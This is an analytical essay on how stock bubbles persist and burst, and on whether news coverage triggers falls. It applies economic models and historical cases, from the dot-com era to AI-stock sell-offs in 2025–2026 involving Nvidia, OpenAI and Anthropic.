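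Most professionals also bet with other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, built a model in which clients can't judge a fund manager's strategy and so judge the manager by past returns. If the manager has invested everything, the money left after a loss is

F₂ = F₁ × (1 − aL)

where F₁ is the money at the start, L is the loss as a fraction, and a is how strongly clients react. At a = 1 clients leave their money where it is. Above 1 they withdraw some.

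The model concerns an underpriced asset, which makes the example simpler. A manager with $100 million buys shares worth $100 each at a price of $80. Other investors become more pessimistic and the price falls to $64, a loss of 20%. If a is 2.5, the fund shrinks by 2.5 times the loss, to $50 million, with $20 million lost and $30 million withdrawn. The manager has to sell 37.5% of the shares to pay the clients, even though the possible gain on each share has risen from 25% to 56%. A manager who has sold short an overpriced share faces the same problem, but is forced to buy, which pushes the price up further.

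Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers who expect clients to withdraw money after losses will bet cautiously from the start. Their assumption that clients know nothing is extreme, and many hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients) limit how quickly clients can leave. But later research found that clients still withdraw money from hedge funds after poor returns, despite these limits. Buying options, as Michael Burry did to bet against Nvidia and Palantir, caps the loss at the price of the options. But options expire, so the buyer must also be right about when the share price will fall.

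### Waiting for the other sellers

Doubters may fail to end a bubble even when together they have enough money to do so. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a bubble that lasts because none of the doubters knows when the others will sell, although all of them know it will burst eventually.

In one model of bubbles, a company's share price and its value both grow at a rate g until an unknown date, when the value's growth slows to a lower rate r. The price keeps growing at g because less careful investors believe in a new era, and the gap between price and value is the bubble. Careful traders discover the bubble one after another over a period η, and none of them can tell whether they are among the first. The bubble bursts when a fraction κ of them have sold.

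A trader who has discovered the bubble can sell now or hold for another month. Holding earns extra growth but risks a crash. If the extra growth is 2.5% a month and a crash would halve the price, holding pays as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 5%. Traders who have just found out think few others know, so they hold.

Abreu and Brunnermeier work out how large the bubble is when it bursts, as a share of the price:

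(g − r) × (1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ

Here λ is the rate at which periods of genuine fast growth end. If λ is 0.1 a year, g − r is 30 percentage points a year, η is four years and κ is one half, the bubble bursts about 2.6 years after it began, when it makes up 54% of the price. Half the traders know about the bubble after two years, and each waits seven months before selling. If the discovery took two years to reach everyone instead of four, the bubble would burst after 1.1 years, at 29% of the price.

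Good financial journalism could therefore shorten a bubble by spreading the discovery faster. But it might have little effect if each reader learns that shares are overpriced without learning that other readers believe it too. In the example, enough traders know about the bubble after two years to end it, but they could not be sure that enough others know until the fourth year.

A public event can solve this problem. If a central banker's speech makes every doubter expect the others to sell, they may all sell at once, even if the speech contains no new facts. If too few sell, the price recovers, and everyone learns from this that the doubters are still too few. In the model, even traders who had left the market earlier then buy back in, so a failed attack strengthens the bubble for a time.

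The market fell sharply at the open on the morning after Greenspan's speech, recovered and then began a long rise, which fits this description. This pattern also fits the simpler explanation that most investors thought Greenspan was mistaken. The model also can't predict which headlines will lead traders to sell at the same time. Traders may ignore an event because they expect others to ignore it. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that markets watched trade figures in the 1980s and Greenspan's statements in the late 1990s.

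### What hedge funds did in the technology boom

Hedge funds come closest to the careful traders in the model. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, collected the quarterly share holdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to report to the SEC from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest price-to-sales ratios. Those shares quadrupled in price in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

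When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, hedge funds had 31% of their share portfolios in technology shares, which made up 21% of the whole market. The funds had raised their allocation from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, just before the final surge. Their holdings reports leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology shares, and found that short selling did not cancel the exposure.

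The funds seem to have knowingly ridden the bubble rather than believed in the new era like everybody else. They tended to cut their holdings of a particular share before its price collapsed and move into others that were still rising. A portfolio copying their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, but the funds showed no such skill elsewhere in the market.

The managers who tried to stay out suffered. Tiger Management, which had the least exposure to technology shares of any large hedge fund manager, closed before the bubble burst. In 1999, Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, bet too early on a collapse, then bought technology shares and held them too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He resigned in April 2000.

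These managers' holdings totaled about 0.3% of the US market, so they could not have caused or ended the boom by themselves. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) covers a wider range of investors. From 1997 to March 2000, institutions such as mutual funds bought more of the newly issued technology shares than individuals did. In March 2000 many institutions sold together, while individuals, particularly customers of discount brokers, sped up their buying. This matches the prediction of Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, but it doesn't show that the institutions had been waiting for each other.

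### Stories that keep doubters waiting

Narratives can add to the delay, for example when past warnings that weren't followed by a crash make readers doubt new ones. Suppose readers think there is an even chance that a forecaster can recognise a bubble. If the forecaster can, a crash follows a warning within a year 50% of the time, and if not, 10% of the time. After one warning and a year without a crash, a sensible reader's confidence in the forecaster falls from 50% to 36%. After three such warnings, it is 15%. Readers therefore pay least attention to the last warning, which may come when prices are highest. The Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble* suggests that people could likewise come to ignore talk of an AI bubble.

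Robert Rubin, the US Treasury secretary, had advised Greenspan not to talk about share prices because it would probably damage his credibility. Some valuation measures have lost credibility in a similar way. According to Crossing Wall Street, Shiller's price-to-earnings ratio, which averages ten years of earnings, had shown US shares as too expensive for almost all of the previous 25 years. That made it little help in choosing when to sell.

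Booms also bring stories about why the old measures no longer apply. The day after Greenspan's speech, Wayne Angell, a former Federal Reserve governor, defended high share prices by pointing to the coming of the "Information Age". But he warned that investors could count that change only once, so if it had justified a Dow of 6,400, it could not later justify 12,000. Many internet companies had no profits, so investors compared their prices with sales instead, as they now do with OpenAI and Anthropic. That comparison doesn't show whether the sales will ever produce a profit.

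Private companies are further protected from doubters because nobody can sell their shares short on an exchange and their prices change only when they raise money. OpenAI had no share price that could fall and alarm other investors between March 2026 and the autumn, when even the reduced valuation it sought was well above March's. Anthropic lost this protection when it listed in November.

### The record of AI warnings

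The recent warnings began with people inside the industry. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. In October the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp correction had grown, and the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared share valuations with those of the internet boom. That month, 54% of the fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey said that AI shares were in a bubble. In November Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said there were "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom. Seven months after Altman's remarks, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

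The table compares the S&P 500, in which AI companies have a large weight, with its level on 3 November 2026. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) gives that level as 7,573.

| Date | Who warned | S&P 500, approximately | Change by 3 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 August 2025 | Sam Altman | 6,470 | +17% |
| 8 October 2025 | Bank of England and the head of the IMF | 6,750 | +12% |
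| 14 October 2025 | Fund managers in a survey | 6,640 | +14% |
| 18 November 2025 | Sundar Pichai | 6,620 | +14% |

Even a 10% fall from the November 2026 level would have left the index above where it stood on each of those dates. Individual AI shares did less well. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) puts Nvidia's market value at $4.49 trillion in March 2026. By mid-November, after the scandal over its chief executive, it was $3.6 trillion, a fifth lower. A warning about the whole market would have a different record from one about Nvidia, and most people who gave warnings did not specify which they meant.

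The survey result comes closest to testing Abreu and Brunnermeier's idea. Prices went on rising even though most fund managers thought AI shares were in a bubble and might have been expected to sell. By December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Sees AI Bubble Coming* (2025) described investors debating whether to cut their AI holdings before a crash or buy more, the same choice traders face in the model. Nobody has published data showing whether the managers who saw a bubble kept buying.

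The Bank of England has continued to issue warnings, often conditional ones. On 1 October 2026 its governor, Andrew Bailey, said that the AI boom could cause wider market shocks if profits or productivity gains fell short, according to The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026). On 9 November he said that investors might be counting on gains that would come late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). In the same speech he said that AI investment was helping the British economy. These warnings are sensible, but they are hard to disprove and give investors no reason to sell on any particular day.

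The Bank is mainly concerned about debt. It counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued so far in 2026, according to *Not everybody always wins* (Dina, 2026). In its November report, the Bank expected the largest technology companies to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in the year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). By Greenspan's own test, a boom funded by debt is more worrying than one funded by shares, because when it ends the losses can reach lenders who never bought an AI share.

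AI shares did fall about a week after Bailey's October warning and again about a week after the November report. Reports on OpenAI's revenue came out on the days of both falls and explain them much better than the warnings do. The Bank or its governor made headlines with warnings four times between 1 October and 26 November, so almost any fall that autumn would have come soon after a warning.

### Whether the warnings were wrong or early

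The people who issued warnings in 2025 may have been mistaken about what AI companies were worth. Suppose a company trades at 40 times its sales when a fair price would be 20 times. If its sales triple, a share price 50% higher would be fair. Anthropic's sales have grown even faster than that. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter as evidence that the boom has a real basis. It concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it, such as thinly profitable applications and speculative data centres.

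Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with efficient markets, defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable fall, and argues that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the fall. People remember Greenspan's speech because a crash eventually came, but they have forgotten most warnings about prices that kept rising.

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested Fama's claim on every case since 1928, including the forgotten ones, in which a US industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases they found, 21 crashed, meaning that shares fell by at least 40% within the next two years. The table shows how the risk of a crash rose with the size of the earlier gain.

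| Gain over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Average returns after the steep rises were still about the same as the market's, as Fama would expect. Health company shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years. If half of such industries lose 40% and the average industry gains 15%, the other half must gain 70%. An investor who sees a 53% chance of a crash could therefore still reasonably hold the shares. Where a crash did come, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after the industry had met the definition of a steep rise. A short seller could lose many clients in that time.

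The 40 cases are not all independent. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment are counted separately in the late 1990s, although they were parts of one boom. Treating all 40 as independent would put the true crash rate between about 37% and 68%, but the real uncertainty is wider. Data from other countries since 1985 gave similar results.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that price rises were more likely to end in a crash when share prices became more volatile, when the rise sped up, when companies issued many new shares and when new companies' shares rose more than old ones'. In the US data, industries with fast sales growth crashed about as often as the others, though sales growth had some predictive value abroad. The US result weakens the most common defence of AI share prices, which is that sales are growing quickly. The record share sales by SpaceX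 and Anthropic in 2026 match the warning sign of heavy share issuance, but Anthropic's fall below its listing price in late November does not fit the pattern of new companies' shares rising more than old ones'.

### Statistical tests for an AI bubble

Statisticians have tried to detect bubbles from prices alone. The usual method estimates how today's price depends on yesterday's:

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + recent changes + random error

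The price has no tendency to rise or fall if δ is 1, but it is explosive if δ is greater than 1, meaning that it tends to rise more the higher it gets. At a δ of 1.01, a $100 share would tend to gain $1 a day and a $200 share $2. The test has to detect small differences, since ordinary growth of 10% a year corresponds to a δ of about 1.0004.

Volatile shares can look explosive by chance, so Sarkar and Wells designed a version of the test that allows volatility to change over time and applied it to twelve large technology and chip companies. They re-estimated δ with each day's price and dated the start of a bubble when the result had stayed above a threshold for two months. The older test, which assumes constant volatility, found bubbles in eleven of the twelve companies between 2022 and 2026. The new one found them in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. Those in Alphabet,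 TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still going on when the data ended in the spring of 2026. The Nasdaq index showed no bubble between 2020 and 2026.

The threshold should give a false alarm about one time in ten, so chance alone would flag roughly one of twelve companies as a bubble. But Sarkar and Wells chose the companies for their size in March 2026, after their share prices had soared, which makes false alarms more likely. For most of the companies, the range of plausible values for δ includes 1, and only Micron's range lies entirely above 1.

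Explosive growth in a share price can be justified. Micron makes a type of memory chip that AI systems need and that was in short supply, so its expected profits may have grown explosively too. A bubble can also end in this test without a crash. Sarkar and Wells give both August and September 2024 as the end of Nvidia's bubble, but its shares reached $147 that November, about eight times their price at the start of 2023.

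The same test dates the dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq from April 1995 to September 2000. The start signal came 20 months before Greenspan's speech and almost five years before the peak, which was far too early to sell. The end signal came six months after the peak, which was far too late.

Researchers using other methods disagree. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (Chelikavada and Bennett, 2025) cites work that found signs of a bubble in the Nasdaq between 2017 and early 2025, whereas Sarkar and Wells found none from 2020. Chelikavada and Bennett looked for patterns in scientific citations and market data from 1994 to 2001 and checked whether they recurred from 2017 to 2024. They mostly did not, which Chelikavada and Bennett take to mean either that there is no AI bubble or that it is of a new kind. Their method can't distinguish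 these possibilities because it is based on only one earlier bubble.

Wang and Chen propose combining price tests with estimates of fundamental value, measures of hype and checks on whether AI spending pays for itself, but they have not yet done so. The estimates of value would probably decide the result. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is 25% overpriced to an investor who thinks it is worth $1 trillion and underpriced to one who thinks it is worth $2 trillion. Price tests can't settle this disagreement because they need a long run of daily prices. OpenAI has none, and Anthropic's began only on 19 November.

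## How coverage can set off or deepen a fall

A front-page article can start a fall in AI share prices without changing anyone's view of what the shares are worth. It can lead investors who already think the shares are overpriced to expect each other to sell, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. When OpenAI's missed sales target became public in December 2026, Russ Mould of the British broker AJ Bell called it "exactly the fear the market currently has about the technology", Inquisitr reported. On that view, the news confirmed a worry that investors already had.

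Small differences in how readily investors sell can decide whether selling spreads. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, models people who each act once a certain number of others have acted. Suppose ten investors own a share. The first will sell on a bad headline, the second once one other person has sold, the third after two, and so on. When the headline appears, all ten sell. If the second investor instead waits for two sellers, the first sells and nobody follows, although a survey would show almost no difference between the two groups. If another article then makes everyone nervous enough to need one seller fewer, the rest of the second group sells too.

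Even if coverage matters a great deal, a researcher comparing articles with prices should therefore expect some very gloomy articles to have no effect and some ordinary ones to come just before a steep fall.

### Forced selling

Some owners have to sell after a fall, whatever they think of the story behind it. An investor might buy $300 of shares with $100 of their own money and $200 from a lender that allows at most $3 of shares for each dollar of the investor's own money. If the shares drop 5%, they are worth $285. The investor still owes $200, so their own stake is $85, which allows them to hold only $255 of shares. They have to sell $30 worth, more than a tenth of the holding, while prices are falling.

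Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen call this a loss spiral in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), because the sale lowers the price, which causes more losses. They also describe a margin spiral, in which lenders respond to more volatile prices by lending less against the same shares. If the lender cut its limit from $3 to $2 of shares per dollar of the investor's own money after the 5% fall, the investor would have to sell $115 of shares instead of $30.

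How much this adds to the feedback strength g depends on how many investors borrow. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, 2021) estimates that each dollar investors move into or out of US shares changes the value of the whole market by about $5. Suppose investors who borrow as heavily as the one above hold 1% of the market. After a 5% fall they sell about 0.1% of the market, which lowers prices by another 0.5%. This selling alone makes g about 0.1, which equals the top of the plausible range for news coverage. If these investors hold 3% of the market, g is about 0.3. The $5 figure is controversial, and estimates for single companies' shares are closer to $1, which would make g about five times smaller.

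Withdrawals from funds have a similar effect. Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford examined US mutual funds from 1980 to 2004 in *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets* (2007). Funds that faced large withdrawals sold shares, which pushed prices down where several such funds owned the same company. Investors who bought from them earned high returns later, so the forced sales had pushed prices below what the facts justified. The risk is probably larger for AI shares, because so many funds own the same few companies.

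### Memories of earlier crashes

Journalists often explain a fall by comparing it with a famous one, and their readers already tend to overestimate the risk of a crash. The survey behind the earthquake finding asks US investors how likely a one-day crash like those of October 1929 or October 1987 is in the next six months. In *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (2016), Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller reported that the average answer between 1989 and 2015 was 19%, and the median 10%. Since the start of 1929, the Dow has had only three one-day falls at least as large as that of 28 October 1929, including that one and most recently in March 2020, which puts the historical chance at about 1.5% in any six months. Investors gave higher answers when the market had recently fallen, especially if the press had covered the fall vividly.

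In *Crash Narratives* (2022), the same three economists collected newspaper articles published after major crashes and used language software to measure how closely other articles resembled them. This method comes closer than most to measuring a narrative because it goes beyond counting gloomy words.

Crash narratives spread widely after they appeared in the news, and they helped predict how much share prices would swing. Bad economic conditions could cause both the stories and the swings, so the researchers went back to the investor survey. They compared people who answered at the same time, and so faced the same economy, but who were likely to respond differently to a crash story. The pattern of answers was consistent with the stories themselves having an effect.

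The result is about volatility, the size of price moves in either direction, so it doesn't show that comparisons with 1929 push prices down. Journalists may also make such comparisons when they sense real danger before it appears in the data.

But volatility alone can cause selling. Some funds aim for a constant level of risk and hold fewer shares when prices swing more. A fund that targets yearly volatility of 15% can put all its money into shares when the market's volatility is 15%, but only three quarters of it when volatility rises to 20%. If talk of 1987 makes traders nervous enough to cause that rise, the fund sells a quarter of its shares, even if nobody there has read the article.

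### "Burning Up"

The best-known article about companies running out of money in a boom is "Burning Up", by Jack Willoughby, the cover story of the US investment weekly *Barron's* dated 20 March 2000. *Barron's* had asked a research firm, Pegasus Research International, to examine 207 internet companies. Pegasus divided each company's cash at the end of 1999 by its rate of cash burn in the last quarter of that year. A company with $60 million in cash that burned $30 million in the quarter had six months left. By this method, 51 of the companies, about 25%, would run out of cash within a year.

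The method was simple, and readers could repeat it from public accounts. It assumed that revenue and spending would stay at the levels of the fourth quarter, when online shops advertise heavily for Christmas, and it ignored any money raised after the end of the year. The article listed Amazon as having ten months of cash, although it acknowledged that the company had borrowed €690 million in February.

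The list did fairly well as a forecast that many of these companies could not carry on alone. Bertelsmann, a German media group, bought the music shop CDNow that summer for a small fraction of its peak value. The online grocer Peapod survived because the Dutch supermarket company Ahold took a majority stake in April. The health website drkoop.com found new investors in August and went bankrupt at the end of 2001. Amazon and the security company Secure Computing carried on for years. A reader who took "out of cash in twelve months" to mean "bankrupt in twelve months" would have been wrong about all five.

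The case that the article burst the bubble is much weaker. The Nasdaq peaked at a close of 5,049 on 10 March and lost 9% over the next three trading days, before the article came out. It fell 3.9% on Monday 20 March, the first trading day after *Barron's* reached readers, but that morning the software company MicroStrategy, whose shares lost more than 60% that day, had also announced that it would restate its past profits. By Wednesday the Nasdaq was above its level of the previous Friday, and by 24 March it was less than 2% below the peak. The index then lost a third of its value by 14 April. Its two worst days in that period followed the breakdown of settlement talks in the US government's case against Microsoft and a bad inflation report.

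By the reversal test, the article affected the index only briefly, if at all. It might have hurt the companies it named more slowly, by making investors and suppliers wary of them. But some of those companies had already lost their funding. Peapod's investors had withdrawn a planned $120 million the week before, and CDNow's merger with the record club Columbia House had fallen through on 13 March. A researcher could look for the article's own effect by comparing companies with eleven months of cash to companies with thirteen, because their finances were almost equally weak but only the first group counted towards the article's 51.

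### DeepSeek and the 95% report

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $589 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best one OpenAI then sold. Investors feared that if good models could be made as cheaply as R1, AI companies would need fewer Nvidia chips.

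The figure that frightened investors most was a training cost of about $5.6 million, from a paper DeepSeek had published in December 2024 about an earlier model. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated in the paper that the total left out earlier research and experiments. The main new development over the weekend before the fall was that DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. As with EntreMed, old facts moved the price once enough people noticed them. The chart ranking was also some evidence that ordinary users liked the model.

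Nvidia regained nearly 9% the next day. By then a rival story was spreading that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it and so raise demand for chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was among those who promoted it.

Forced selling probably played a minor part. Some funds offer twice Nvidia's daily return, so they have to reset their borrowing every evening and sell shares after a fall. After a 17% drop, funds with $6 billion of investors' money between them would have sold about $2 billion of shares (twice 17% of $6 billion), compared with around $100 billion of Nvidia shares traded that day.

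In August 2025, much weaker evidence caught investors' attention. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from the NANDA research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, despite spending $30 billion to $40 billion. It drew on a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations, and answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

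The 95% matches the researchers' figures for AI tools built for a particular business. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use with a measurable benefit. The 95% includes the 40% of organisations that had never considered one. A quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. By comparison, about 40% of organisations had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use.

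The sample was also small. If the 5% comes from the 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 16%. The researchers relied more on what people told them than on companies' accounts, and warned that the figures were only directionally accurate. Many headlines left out these limitations. In its headline on 18 August, *Fortune* reported that 95% of pilots were failing, but the researchers' own figures imply about 75%.

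The next day the Nasdaq fell 1.5%, Nvidia 3.5% and Palantir 9%. The MIT document dated from July, so the change was again in how much attention it got. Investors were also weighing Sam Altman's remark from a few days earlier that they were overexcited, and a short seller had just attacked Palantir's valuation.

The story behind SoftBank's fall in June 2026 was that OpenAI might delay its listing. The plan was new to outsiders, and the story was right about the delay.

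### The sell-off of 4 December 2026

Chip shares in the US rose on Thursday 3 December, and Korean shares followed on Friday morning. The Kospi, Korea's main share index, opened up 1.83%, above 5,600 for the first time in a month. It closed down 5.01%, nearly 7% below its opening level, as Park reported in *KOSPI's 7-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns* (2026). The selling triggered a "sidecar", a five-minute pause in computerised sell orders that the Korean exchange uses to interrupt the kind of feedback described above. Japan's Nikkei index fell 2.7%, partly because of SoftBank, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

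*The Wall Street Journal* had published its story about OpenAI's missed sales target late on Thursday, New York time. It revealed that annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% short of the target, which matters a lot for a company whose value depends on growth. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that demand had slowed among both businesses and consumers, and Xinhua mentioned a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. CNBC quoted a source as saying that OpenAI still believed its broader trends were strong.

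In a second story, the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for its quarterly filing. Investors already had some reason to suspect this. Companies usually file straight after their earnings call, and Nvidia's had been more than two weeks earlier. On Tuesday its finance chief, Colette Kress, had talked about needing to work through more of the company's risks. On Thursday senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about an affair with a woman whom US officials link to Chinese intelligence, and about chips smuggled to China.

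The next table follows Nvidia's share price through the day.

| Time in New York | Change in Nvidia's shares | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8:42 a.m., before trading opened | −4% | CFi.CN |
| Later, still before the open | more than −6% | The News International |
| Lowest point of the morning | nearly −9% | Inquisitr |
| 1:53 p.m. | −7.6% | Associated Press |
| Close | −7.8% | Xinhua |
| After the close | a further −3.5% | MarketWatch |

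CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入未达标 AI芯片股集体重挫* (2026), a Chinese report from 8:42 a.m., attributed Nvidia's 4% fall to OpenAI alone. The News International's *Nvidia likely to delay its quarterly financial report* (2026) gave the larger fall under a headline about the filing. By the evening, The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed Nvidia's fall to Semafor's reporting and the falls of other AI companies to *The Wall Street Journal*'s. That division doesn't fit the earlier prices, since Nvidia had already lost 4% while reporters were still writing only about OpenAI.

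If the OpenAI story caused the 4%, the filing would account for roughly the other half of the day's fall. A comparison with 8 October, when the news was only about OpenAI, gives a similar estimate. CoreWeave fell 8% that day and Nvidia 2.9%. CoreWeave fell 12% in December, so a proportional fall for Nvidia would have been about 4.4%.

Other chipmakers' share prices suggest a different answer. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom each fell about 8%, as much as Nvidia, and neither had an overdue filing. Either Semafor's report added almost nothing to Nvidia's fall, or investors who lost faith in Nvidia sold other chip shares too. The second is quite possible, because many people hold these companies through the same funds. But rivals should gain a little if Nvidia is in trouble, so its overdue filing can't easily explain why AMD and Broadcom fell so far.

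The November jobs report, out at 8:30 a.m., was also surprisingly weak. It should have hurt companies of every kind, but more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The index still lost 1.47% because its biggest companies are technology companies, and the technology sector fell by more than 3.8%. London's FTSE 100, which contains few technology companies, rose 0.5%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell as traders bet on fewer interest rate rises in 2027. Lower yields usually help the shares of fast-growing companies, so the fall in AI shares might have been even worse without the jobs report. Mould also attributed the fall to warnings that week from OpenAI, Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare that companies should upgrade their encryption quickly.

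Anthropic's shares were down 2% before the open but finished 4% higher, according to Deutscher. If investors had simply lost faith in AI, they would have sold Anthropic too. They may have decided that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic, which would make *The Wall Street Journal*'s story bad news for OpenAI's suppliers but good news for Anthropic. Anthropic's timing was also lucky, because Inquisitr had reported the evening before that it would join the Nasdaq-100. Funds that track the index were expected to buy about $6 billion of its shares.

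Nvidia confirmed the delay after trading closed. It admitted in its filing that senior managers had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top", according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The board's audit committee had decided on Thursday that investors could no longer rely on the company's last assessment of its financial controls or on the auditor's report about them, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Semafor had therefore correctly reported a serious problem. Gil Luria, an analyst at the broker D.A. Davidson, took some comfort from the filing because it indicated that the weak controls had not led to errors in the accounts. The shares still fell another 3.5%, for a total drop of about 11% since Thursday's close.

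### Applying the reversal test

One could try to apply the reversal test to the five AI episodes by looking at what prices did next. The price changes in the last column are measured from the close before the fall unless the table gives another date.

| Episode | Trigger | New facts? | Fall that day | What came next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap models | Few; the cost figure was a month old | Nvidia −17% | Nvidia −10% after a day, −18% after a week, −16% after a month |
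| 19 August 2025 | MIT report on returns from AI | A small survey, published in July | Nvidia −3.5% | Nvidia level after a week, −3% after a month |
| June 2026 | Reports that OpenAI might delay its listing | Yes, a plan | SoftBank fell | OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing in September |
| 8 October 2026 | Report of $50 billion in annualised revenue at OpenAI, not $70 billion | Partly; much of the gap was accounting | Nvidia −2.9% | Nvidia −47.5% between 6 October and 20 November |
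| 4 December 2026 | Reports on OpenAI's sales and Nvidia's filing | Yes, in both | Nvidia −7.8% | A further −3.5% after the close |

The DeepSeek episode can support almost any value of g between zero and 0.9, depending on the date chosen. One day after the fall, Nvidia had recovered 44% of it, which in the toy model would make g 0.44. A week after the fall it had recovered nothing, but investors that day were reacting to new US tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. On 20 February the price was within 2% of where it had started, which implies a g of about 0.9. A week after that, following Nvidia's quarterly results, it was again 16% below its starting price.

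The August fall reversed completely within a week. A widely shared but weak survey may have briefly worsened investors' mood, but the fall and recovery could also be chance. Nvidia's shares often move 2.5% in a day for no obvious reason, and random daily moves of that size typically produce a net change of about 5.6% over five trading days and 11% over a month. A 3.5% fall and its recovery are well within that range.

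The October case is misleading in the opposite way. By the test, Nvidia's continued fall would mean that the revenue report contained bad and lasting news, but much else happened in the following six weeks. CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that AI shares sold off on 5 November after Democratic election victories raised the possibility that governments would pause data centre construction. Huang resigned a few days later. Nvidia lost 14% on 20 November alone, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026), and Reuters reported the same day that the SEC was looking into possible accounting issues at the company. Without the 20 November loss, Nvidia's fall since 6 October would have been about 39%. Very little of the fall can have come from a dispute over how OpenAI counts its sales.

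The test can also wrongly classify a reaction to a real event as sentiment. When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, AI shares jumped, but the Associated Press' *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026) reported that the gains were gone the next day. The test would therefore classify the jump as sentiment, even though Huang really was back in charge and investors may have reconsidered what his return was worth.

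Five cases are too few to settle the question unless the reversals were very large. Suppose that falls caused by mood recover by an average of two percentage points over the following week. With random weekly moves of 5.6%, a researcher would need roughly 31 such falls to detect the recovery with reasonable confidence, by the same calculation as for Tetlock's column. Comparing each company with others in its industry would reduce the noise, but on most of these days the other companies fell for the same reasons.

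The list is also biased, because it contains only days when shares fell and journalists had a story to explain the fall. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper gave the same training cost, and the MIT document of July 2025 gave the same 95% figure, but Nvidia's shares did not collapse on either occasion. To find out how often an article sets off a fall, a researcher would have to start with all the alarming articles about AI finances, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were followed by a fall.
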